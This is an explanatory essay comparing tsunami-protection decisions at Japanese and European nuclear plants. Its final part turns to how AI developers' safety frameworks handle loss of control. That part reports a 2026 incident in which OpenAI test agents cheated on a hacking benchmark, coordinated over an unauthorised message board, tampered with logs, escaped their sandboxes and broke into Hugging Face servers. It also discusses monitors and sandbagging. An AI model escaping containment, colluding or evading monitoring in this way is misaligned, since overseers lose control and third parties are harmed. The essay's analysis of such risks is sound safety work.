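The company had started with an estimate as low as TEPCO's. Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), two of its engineers, write in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* that staff searched old documents, interviewed people at a nearby beach and arrived at about 3 metres. But in 1968 the company set up a committee of nine experts in civil engineering, geophysics and other fields. They warned that an earthquake further south than those of 1896 and 1933, like the ones in 869 or 1611, might send a higher wave to Onagawa. Nobody could yet calculate how high. The experts advised that high ground was an effective defence and that about 15 metres would be enough,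 and the company built the site at 14.8 metres.

| | Onagawa (m) | Fukushima Daiichi (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First estimate of the highest tsunami | about 3 | 3.1 |
| Estimate by the JSCE method, 2002 | 13.6 | 5.7 |
| Ground under the main buildings | 14.8 | 10 (Units 1 to 4) |
| Ground at the seawater pumps | 14.8 | 4 |
| Tsunami of 2011 | about 13 | about 13 |

Tohoku Electric kept revising its tsunami estimate, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) lists among the main differences from TEPCO. Before the company applied to build Unit 2 at Onagawa in 1987, its employees looked for sand left by the 869 tsunami on the Sendai plain, years before TEPCO did the same in Fukushima. They concluded that the water on the Sendai plain had been 2.5 to 3 metres high and had reached about 3 kilometres inland. They judged that the 1611 tsunami had been larger at Onagawa than the 869 one,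 and their simulation of it gave a height of 9.1 metres. The company then protected the slope below the plant with concrete up to 9.7 metres.

Like TEPCO two decades later, the company used the height of the sand to estimate the height of the water, although sand shows only the minimum height the water reached. The mistake did little harm at Onagawa because the company also simulated the 1611 tsunami, and the site was already well above both estimates.

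The margin in 2011 was very small. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, to 13.8 metres, so the highest water on the gauge was about 80 centimetres below it. The water left marks around the edge of the site at 13.2 to 14.0 metres, which suggests there was almost no margin in places. Some water came up through a seawater channel and flooded part of the lowest basement of Unit 2's reactor building. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that two of the plant's eight emergency generators and four of its five outside power lines were damaged.

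The popular explanation credits one far-sighted person. Eco-Business' *Japanese nuclear plant survived tsunami, offers clues* cites a past executive who insisted on building higher than others thought necessary, along with a newer design and "a bit of luck". According to Sasagawa and Hirata, the company had compared possible ground levels and already favoured about 15 metres before the experts gave their opinion. Sasagawa and Hirata do not explain why it preferred that level, so tsunamis may have been only one of the reasons.

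Judgment still explains most of the result. The committee took earthquakes seriously even though nobody knew what waves they had caused at Onagawa, and the company put the pumps in pits dug into the high ground. It also built the intake channels to hold about 40 minutes of cooling water, which mattered when the sea fell below the intakes for several minutes. But the last metre was luck, because a site at 13 metres would also have looked generous next to a 3-metre estimate, and the sea would have covered it.

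### Tokai Daini

The Tokai Daini plant, about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, belongs to the Japan Atomic Power Company. The earthquake cut all its outside power, so it depended on three diesel generators cooled by seawater pumps. The company had been building a wall to keep tsunamis out of the two pits that held the pumps, and sealing the holes where pipes entered the pits. It finished the 6.1-metre wall on 9 March 2011.

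Two days later the water at the pumps rose to about 5.4 metres above the local reference level. The company had sealed only one of the pits. Water entered the other pit through the open holes and disabled a pump, so the operators had to shut down the generator it cooled. The other two generators kept running. Acton and Hibbs think the plant would almost certainly have lost all three without this work.

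It is harder to establish whether the government's 2002 forecast prompted the wall. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that the company based its design height on Ibaraki Prefecture's model of a tsunami earthquake like that of 1677, and raised the height from 4.9 metres to 5.7. The 1677 earthquake was one of the three behind the forecast, but a planner who rejected the forecast could still have used it, because it had happened off that coast. Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer who represents people calling for the prosecution of TEPCO's executives, argued in a 2019 presentation that Tokai Daini's tsunami measures followed the forecast, but he may have meant other work, such as waterproofing buildings. The evidence best supports the view that the prefecture's model led to the wall and that the forecast may have influenced other measures.

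The wave was also much smaller there. A 6.1-metre wall around the pumps at Fukushima Daiichi would have been about 7 metres too low.

TEPCO's other plant on this coast, Fukushima Daini, is the clearest case of luck. It is about 12 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi and was designed for a tsunami about 5 metres high. The tsunami that hit it was about 9 metres high and damaged nine of its twelve generators, by Synolakis and Kânoğlu's count. TEPCO's method had failed at Daini as it had at Daiichi, but one of Daini's four outside power lines held, and the plant avoided a meltdown.

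### Floods in France and India

In December 1999, a storm at high tide pushed the sea over the defences of the Blayais plant in south-western France. The water flooded two reactor units and cut part of their power, and the storm blocked the roads and some telephone links. French inspectors found that the dikes were too low and that the rooms holding emergency equipment had too little protection.

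The French regulator treated this as a flaw in the method, not just in one plant. It ordered all 19 nuclear stations to list everything that could flood them, reassess their protection and consider several natural hazards striking at once. Every station had to waterproof its building foundations and the rooms with emergency equipment, and some had to raise their dikes. The work took seven years and cost the plants' owner, Électricité de France, 110 million euros, according to Acton and Hibbs. The company also began planning for a blackout of three days instead of one.

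Belgium reviewed its plants in 2006 and 2007, partly in light of Blayais, but had not carried out all of the recommendations by 2011. Japanese industry officials told Acton and Hibbs that their country's safety experts knew about Blayais but did not rigorously re-examine flood protection at home.

The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was an even closer precedent. At the Madras plant in Kalpakkam, on India's south-east coast, the sea normally stood 3 metres below the floor of the pump house. The tsunami raised it to 1.9 metres above the floor, without warning, and flooded the pumps. The operators still shut the running reactor down safely. The IAEA responded by starting a project on tsunami hazards, supported mainly by Japan and the United States, and revising its flood guidance. Japanese specialists took part, but Acton and Hibbs found that the results did not reach practice in time for Fukushima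 Daiichi.

Both floods showed that the sea could exceed a plant's design height and reach important equipment, though Japanese engineers could not use them to estimate how large a tsunami to expect off Fukushima. After Blayais, the French regulator made every other plant find out what would happen in that case, which did not require agreement on how large the next storm would be.

### Six rules on the evidence of 2008

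A good rule would have led someone in July 2008 to protect Fukushima Daiichi and been affordable at every other plant. The table applies six candidate rules to what TEPCO knew then. The water had to rise above 4 metres to reach the ground at the pumps and above 10 metres to reach the main buildings.

| Rule | What it implied for Fukushima Daiichi |
| --- | --- |
| Design for the largest tsunami recorded at the site | About 3 to 4 metres, so no new protection |
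| Assume the region's largest earthquake could happen in front of the plant | 13.6 to 15.7 metres, so protection |
| Weigh the rival theories and ignore anything rarer than once in 10,000 years | Protection, with most plausible weights |
| Leave an earthquake out only on positive evidence that it cannot happen | Protection |
| Keep the reactors cool whatever causes a flood or blackout | Protection, without agreeing on a wave height |
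| Take cheap measures while a study runs | Some protection within a few years |

### Records and regions

Designing for the largest known tsunami at the site is the easiest rule to check, but it would have failed. The Onahama gauge had recorded 3.1 metres, and the sand geologists had found near the plant by 2008 was below 4 metres. The same rule would have put the Onagawa plant on low ground. Evacuees suing the state argue in court papers published by Japan's science ministry (MEXT, 2026) that JSCE dropped the principle of the largest recorded tsunami when it revised its method in 2016.

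Whether a wider search for past earthquakes would have helped depends on the distance. The IAEA recommended in 2002 that planners consider geophysical events within 150 kilometres of a plant, and in 2010 it extended the distance to 300. By the positions in the 1974 Soviet catalogue, the earthquakes of 869 and 1611 were both about 270 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, the 1677 earthquake off Boso was about 300 away, and the 1896 earthquake about 370. A 150-kilometre circle would have left out all four, while a 300-kilometre circle would have included the first two and perhaps the third. These positions are rough, and the faults were long enough that parts of them may have been nearer. TEPCO's managers also met in 2008, two years before the IAEA extended the distance.

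The rule requires engineers both to find past earthquakes and to consider that they could happen elsewhere. An engineer who modeled the 1677 earthquake at its original location off Boso would have calculated a much smaller wave at Fukushima than one who moved it north. Synolakis and Kânoğlu recommend moving it, because a few centuries of records cannot show where the largest earthquake will strike next. TEPCO moved it in its 2008 trial runs, so the company had already applied the rule but declined to use the result.

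The difficulty is deciding where a region ends. An expert statement from a lawsuit over the Ikata plant in western Japan, published by the campaign group 伊方原発をとめる会 (2021), recounts that planners raised their assumed earthquake for the Nankai Trough to magnitude 9 after 2011. They in effect treated two different trenches as one region. Someone using the same reasoning in 2008 could have assumed that an earthquake like Sumatra's in 2004 could happen at the Japan Trench, and so expected something like the 2011 disaster, but would also have had to expect it at many other trenches.

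Japanese plants now plan for much larger tsunamis. Ibaraki Prefecture (2021) gives Tokai Daini's new design tsunami as 17.1 metres at the seawall, about three times the height of the wave that reached the plant in 2011. Onagawa's owner has revised the plant's design tsunami height to 23.1 metres and built a 29-metre wall.

### Weighing rival theories

With a frequency cut-off, planners don't have to either include a disputed earthquake at full strength or leave it out, but the result depends on who decides how much weight to give it. In a 2006 trial analysis, TEPCO estimated that a tsunami above 10 metres would occur once in 100,000 to 1,000,000 years.

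Onagawa's owner now uses a more cautious procedure. Yokoyama, Nakagawa and Kanno (2024), in *Tsunami PRA for Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant Unit 2*, describe how the company's analysts handle disagreement among experts. Researchers dispute, for example, whether the 1611 earthquake was a tsunami earthquake or a break within the sinking plate, so the analysts calculate with both possibilities. Where they set weights without a questionnaire, they follow a simple scheme:

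- Where current knowledge gives little basis for choosing, each theory gets 50 percent.
- Where the data favour one theory, it gets 70 percent and the other 30.
- Where the data give no real need for a second theory but it remains possible, it still gets 10 percent.

The analysts also include giant earthquakes that nobody has recorded, such as a rupture running from eastern Hokkaido to Iwate. They leave out a repeat of the 2011 earthquake because government forecasters put its chance in the next 50 years at almost zero.

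With these weights, we can roughly repeat TEPCO's analysis. Suppose a tsunami earthquake strikes the trench off Fukushima once in 530 years if the 2002 forecast is right, and never if it is wrong. The yearly frequency of water above 10 metres is then 1/530, times the weight on the forecast, times the share of such earthquakes that would flood the main buildings.

| Weight on the forecast | If 20 percent flood the buildings | If 50 percent do | If 80 percent do |
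| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | once in 26,500 years | once in 10,600 | once in 6,600 |
| 30 percent | once in 8,800 | once in 3,500 | once in 2,200 |
| 50 percent | once in 5,300 | once in 2,100 | once in 1,300 |

Seven of the nine combinations are more frequent than once in 10,000 years, and an eighth is very close. Both of TEPCO's 2008 runs with such an earthquake flooded the buildings, so the left-hand column is probably too optimistic. An engineer following this rule would therefore most likely have included the earthquake, even after giving the forecast less weight than its rival.

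The scheme was developed after the accident, so nobody could have insisted on it in 2008. But the weakness it addresses was visible then. An analyst who can give a government forecast a weight of 1 percent without having to explain why can get almost any answer. Setting a minimum weight for any theory that qualified experts still hold makes that harder.

### Requiring proof that something cannot happen

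One expert whom TEPCO consulted in 2008 wanted the company to have "positive evidence" before it ignored the forecast. Under that rule, TEPCO would have had to show that the plates off Fukushima slid past each other without building up strain. It had only a theory that they did, so it would have had to protect the plant.

The rule is very expensive when nobody can get the proof. The Ikata plant is about 130 kilometres across the sea from Mount Aso, a volcano that had a gigantic eruption about 90,000 years ago. In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court ordered the owner, Shikoku Electric Power, to keep Unit 3 shut because the judges could not conclude that the chance of flows of hot gas and ash reaching the plant was small enough.

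In September 2018 other judges of the same court lifted the order. They found no solid grounds for expecting such an eruption while the plant was running. They also reasoned that society in general accepts the risk, since Japan takes no particular precautions against an eruption of that size.

The 2018 result looks right, at least on cost. If such an eruption happens once in 90,000 years and would cause a nuclear loss of 13 trillion yen, the expected loss is about 150 million yen a year. At 10 yen per kilowatt-hour, an 890-megawatt reactor like Ikata Unit 3 generates electricity worth more than that in a day. No door or spare battery would protect a plant from a cloud of hot ash, so the only precaution the court could order was a shutdown. The eruption would devastate much of the region with or without a nuclear plant.

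Their argument about what society accepts is weaker. TEPCO's managers could have said in 2008 that Japan's disaster planners took no precautions against a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima either. People living near the plant had not accepted the risk of a 15.7-metre tsunami, because TEPCO had not told them about it. A lack of preparation may mean that people have weighed a hazard and accepted it, or that they have never heard of it.

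An engineer could have checked in 2008 how Fukushima differed from Ikata. The forecast earthquake was about 170 times more frequent than one eruption in 90,000 years, and the plant could have taken precautions without shutting down. A rule requiring proof that a disaster is impossible ignores these differences, so it would have given the right answer at Fukushima Daiichi, but by reasoning that fails elsewhere.

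### Protecting the cooling whatever the cause

Engineers can also set aside the question of wave height and ask how a plant would cope if the sea flooded it. Taiwan's Chinshan plant has reactors of essentially the same design as Fukushima Daiichi Units 2 and 3. Its designers expected a tsunami of up to 10.73 metres and built the plant at 12 metres, only 1.3 metres higher. But they also put two gas-turbine generators at 22 metres and two water reservoirs at 62 metres, where a wave slightly higher than expected would not have reached them.

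Belgium added similar protection to an old plant at Doel, on an estuary. Engineers had not designed its first two reactors to survive a long blackout or the loss of cooling water after an earthquake. After a safety review in the 1980s, the owner put up a separate building with extra generators and cooling.

TEPCO itself used this reasoning in 2002. According to court papers published by MEXT, its new tsunami estimate was slightly higher than the motor of a seawater pump that cooled a generator at Unit 6. TEPCO reported that Unit 6 would still have emergency power because another generator there was air-cooled and would work at any tsunami height. It also planned to raise the pump motor as a precaution. The air-cooled generator was the one that survived on 11 March 2011, but TEPCO had not secured Units 1 to 4 in the same way.

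This rule works only if it assumes a severe emergency. European safety experts told Acton and Hibbs that the Fukushima Daiichi reactors probably met the American standard for blackouts, which required a plant to survive without alternating current for four to eight hours. After the accident, the French regulator found that only one French reactor, then still under construction, had an alternative to its normal source of cooling water. A reviewer in 2008 who relied on foreign blackout rules might therefore have approved the plant. To find the weakness, the reviewer would have had to assume that the flood wrecked everything on low ground at once and that help was days away. NISA's 2006 study group had already made the first assumption.

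Tokai Daini's owner now plans for the possibility that its seawall might be too low, without needing to know why. According to Ibaraki Prefecture, the plant will have a 20-metre seawall and also defences against a 24-metre tsunami, which the company expects less than once in a million years. These defences include watertight buildings, air-cooled generators at 11 metres, and mobile power trucks parked at two separate places more than 20 metres up. The JSCE method alone would give the company no reason to prepare for the 24-metre wave.

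Following the rule would have revealed the right problem at Fukushima Daiichi even if every seismologist had rejected the 2002 forecast. It would probably also cost less than a high wall, although nobody can be sure it would have prevented the accident.

### Cheap measures while a study runs

TEPCO's managers sent the question of the earthquake source to JSCE in 2008, and the tsunami came a little over 31 months later. Under a rule of interim protection, they would have had to use that time to protect the plant.

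The emergency seawater pumps were a known weak point. A note quoted in court papers published by MEXT records a briefing on them. Their motors were 5.6 metres above the reference line, and the JSCE method gave a highest water level of 5.6 metres, which left no margin. Experiments had shown that a motor would fail about a minute after water reached it. When TEPCO worked on the motors in 2009, it allowed only for a 6.1-metre tsunami.

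Tokai Daini is the best evidence that interim measures can work, because they saved two generators with only half of the sealing done. Such work can start before anyone has a final estimate of the wave height, since each sealed room or raised motor is useful by itself, unlike a breakwater, which is useless until most of it is built.

The rule also has a weakness. After fitting a few doors, managers may feel that the urgency has gone and let the study run for years, so the interim protection can become permanent. The rule therefore needs a deadline for the study.

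### What each measure was worth

The break-even probability can be stated per year, which makes it possible to compare it directly with a forecast. A measure pays for itself if

annual chance of the accident > cost ÷ (loss × years of operation × chance that the measure works)

The judgment published by Courts of Japan (2022) put TEPCO's loss at 13.321 trillion yen. It was later reversed on liability, so the sum is still a reasonable guide to the size of the damage. The calculation assumes 20 more years of operation and a measure that always works, and it does not discount future losses.

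A 50-billion-yen breakwater, in line with TEPCO's rough estimate, is then worth its cost if the annual chance of an accident is above 1.9 in 10,000, or about 1 in 5,300. For comparison, Chubu Electric expected in 2011 to spend about 100 billion yen on a seawall and other protection against flooding and loss of cooling at its Hamaoka plant. That would be worth its cost if the annual chance were above about 1 in 2,700.

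The French programme spent 110 million euros on the cheaper measures at 19 stations, an average of 5.8 million each. At 150 yen to the euro, that average is about 870 million yen, close to the invented figure of 1 billion yen used earlier for doors and batteries. Spending that much is worthwhile if the accident is more likely than about once in 300,000 years.

| Measure | Pays if an accident is more frequent than | Combinations in the earlier table that justify it |
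| --- | --- | --- |
| Seawall and other protection, 100 billion yen | once in 2,700 years | 3 of 9 |
| Breakwater, 50 billion yen | once in 5,300 years | 5 of 9, one only just |
| Waterproofing at the French average cost | once in 300,000 years | 9 of 9 |

These thresholds are rough. If a measure has a 50 percent chance of working, the accident must be twice as likely to justify it. Discounting future losses at 3 percent a year raises each threshold by about a third. The French average is probably too low for Fukushima Daiichi, because some French stations needed little work and doors at Fukushima Daiichi would have had to hold back several metres of water.

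But these corrections are too small to close the gap. If waterproofing had cost 2.6 billion yen, three times the French average, it would still have been worth the money if a tsunami above 10 metres was expected about once in 100,000 years. That was the highest frequency in TEPCO's 2006 estimate, so even the company's most reassuring analysis did not clearly justify doing nothing. At the lowest frequency, once in a million years, only about 270 million yen of protection would have been worthwhile.

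A single frequency cut-off can therefore lead to too little protection or too much. An engineer who ignores every event rarer than once in 10,000 years will refuse a cheap door that is well worth buying to guard against such an event, and may approve a seawall against a once-in-9,000-years event that does not justify the cost. On the evidence available in 2008, the best rule for Fukushima Daiichi would have been to protect the cooling against any flood, start with the cheapest measures at once, and use the weighted forecast to decide whether to build anything as expensive as a breakwater.

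## How do AI developers and regulators decide which failures to guard against?

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers each company has chosen to test its models for and what it does when a model reaches a set threshold. If a company leaves a danger off the list, it has not promised to test for it or guard against it.

One danger these documents cover is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. It had caused no known disaster when the companies wrote their frameworks, so they couldn't judge it by its track record. In July 2026 a limited form of it happened at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

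### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its second version of April 2025, covers only severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
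- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach the size given above.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021 or so.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

Three areas meet the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat without a ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too.

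A danger that has never happened can easily pass this screen. The "net new" criterion almost requires it to be unprecedented, and OpenAI accepts in a footnote that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

Measurability is the criterion most likely to exclude an unfamiliar danger. A danger could be plausible and enormous and still be excluded because nobody has built a good test for it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. OpenAI could reply that a threshold can't trigger anything without a test. That is a fair reason to wait before setting a threshold, but it doesn't justify taking fewer precautions in the meantime.

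### The lower tier

Capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the five criteria go into a lower tier, which OpenAI calls Research Categories. There are five:

- Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown.
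- Undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or the programs that supervise the model.
- Sandbagging, which means doing worse on a safety test than the model could.
- Nuclear and radiological weapons.

The first four all bear on loss of control. For this tier, OpenAI promises to study the threats, develop tests and publish summaries "where feasible". It also lists a potential response for each category. For autonomous replication, that response is to move the category into the tracked tier, but OpenAI doesn't state what finding would lead it to do so.

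The first version of the framework tracked most of this under the heading "Model Autonomy". In 2025 OpenAI split that category, keeping AI self-improvement in the tracked tier and moving long-range autonomy and replication to a lower one. It said the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough. So the company demoted part of loss of control because researchers understood it poorly, not because anyone had found it less dangerous.

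The company makes these decisions internally. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints its members and makes the final decision. Company leaders can also decide without the group. The board can reverse these decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and ask for reports.

OpenAI records changes to its categories in a public change log. It keeps the advisory group's reasoning in internal documents, and employees can request summaries. It reviews the framework at least once a year and can reopen a category when it learns something significant. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, as long as it says so publicly, the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and it stays more protective than the other developer.

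There is also some doubt about who assesses catastrophic risks at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Other frameworks and the law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. It names four risks that every signatory has to assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks. A company that signs therefore can't leave out loss of control when it chooses which risks to assess, however immature the research is.

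OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company applies this code and California's law on frontier AI. Its threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It divides loss of control into three tiers. A model in the first tier can finish complex tasks and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A model in the second tier matches an expert human on long tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. In the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether the model is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

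This document has the strictest rules for recording an exclusion. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it must record why, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop being valid. For models covered by the EU law, it must redo the assessment if something seriously undermines the reasoning, such as a major incident. It also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. But OpenAI judges for itself whether its reasoning has failed, and the rules mainly cover publicly released models, with internal use included only "in some cases".

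OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim the model is safe. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction.

Before Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the policy set capability thresholds for weapons and for AI research. It addressed loss of control only indirectly, through the AI research threshold. Once a model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions.

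The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes a level at which a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. DeepMind plans to respond with automated monitoring of the model's reasoning, and it called this approach exploratory.

| Document | Treatment of loss of control |
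| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's first framework, 2023 | Tracked, as part of "Model Autonomy" |
| OpenAI's second framework, April 2025 | Self-improvement tracked, the rest in the lower tier |
| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Covered once a model can do enough AI research |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | One of four risks that signatories must assess |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Its own levels, called exploratory |
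| OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | Its own tiers, mostly called exploratory |

By early 2026, AI developers and regulators were paying attention to loss of control, but most protections against it depended on tests and thresholds that the developers themselves considered unfinished.

### July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, taking many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. OpenAI kept them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability.

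The agents got out of the sandboxes and onto the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The main model involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release.

The agents were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 (93/198 divided by 7/700). Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they kept going, without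 improving their scores, because they had misjudged how the test was marked.

Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, another research nonprofit, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that they tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical in their written reasoning.

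These figures have limits because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI restricted them to the week of 7 to 13 July, although the earliest related activity was in May. They had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Wijk said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the bigger problem was that the model was often too easily persuaded by the rogue agents' own reasoning. The broad picture is still fairly secure, since OpenAI's own investigation and Hugging Face's records also support it.

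OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents:

- In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed two days later.

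The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or see its significance. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

The incident was the largest of its kind, but there were others. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta also reported a smaller case, according to The Indian Express.

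### How OpenAI had classed the danger beforehand

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had described something close to this. It warned that if a model rated High in cyberattacks could also act alone for long periods, it might get around sandboxes and monitoring, and so damage the company's ability to track every other risk. The listed safeguards included protection against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, before any large-scale use inside the company. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyberattacks were the only category that triggered this protection.

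People had already argued about when this safeguard applied. In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability, and safety experts claimed that the company had not put the required safeguard in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not shown.

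The wording allows both readings, because the phrase about autonomy appears in the column that describes the risk but not in the column that lists the safeguards. But OpenAI's reading had a serious weakness. It made a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, a capability that OpenAI had not learned to measure well and had placed in the lower tier because the threat model for it was immature.

Even under the critics' reading, the rule might not have prevented the July incident, because it covered large-scale internal use and only a few employees were using the research model. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its best models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running on the ExploitGym tests, which measured how dangerous OpenAI's models were and ran with safeguards deliberately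 reduced.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described a two-week pause in one stage of training for its newest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold.

OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches. OpenAI has also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which would have mattered on 27 June.

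OpenAI thinks these measures would have worked in July. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems when run with the instructions and software in customers' versions. OpenAI designed the tests behind both estimates after the event, when it knew what to look for. Cutting 700 attackers a hundredfold would still leave seven, which might be enough for a break-in when one agent can share a discovery with all the others through a message board.

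OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But when OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that its new model Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, the announcement still linked to the 2025 version. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers.

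OpenAI has therefore kept the categories but added protections that don't depend on them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors every internal use that involves tools. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

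This is a better approach to poorly understood dangers, because a sandbox cut off from the internet helps contain an agent whatever its reason for trying to leave, much as spare batteries at Fukushima Daiichi would have helped whatever caused the blackout. The approach is still weaker on who decides, because OpenAI judges its own evidence and says only that the advisory group "may" review these decisions.

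### How much evidence is enough?

AI abilities can improve quickly and unexpectedly, so governments often have to decide how to respond to a risk before there is much evidence about it. The International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025 by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Rules made early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared and some harms impossible to prevent.

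In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety plans for the largest AI models. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. This concern is reasonable, because rules written in 2024 for the dangers people then discussed most could easily have focused on released products and missed an unreleased prototype in a test. A year later Newsom signed the narrower law that OpenAI's governance framework now applies.

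The opposite view is that evidence of serious harm may arrive too late to use. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the July attack is a major warning and might be the last one. She expects AI abilities to improve extremely fast over the following six months. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of half a year earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

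That figure is a personal impression, and the incident only partly supports it. The agents could coordinate, persist for days and get through real defences without anyone directing them. But they were trying to pass a test, and they sometimes got in one another's way. OpenAI describes the episode as an outlier that needed an unusual combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. OpenAI had not predicted that combination, though, and in Anthropic's cases agents reached outside systems without it.

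Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an observation. The July intrusion exposed limited data and injured nobody, so it doesn't qualify if a government requires severe harm on the scale of OpenAI's definition. If a government requires only that a system has escaped its developer's control outside a laboratory exercise, the evidence now exists. The second standard seems more sensible for dangers that could be irreversible, because a government that waits for severe harm can act only after the loss it wanted to prevent.

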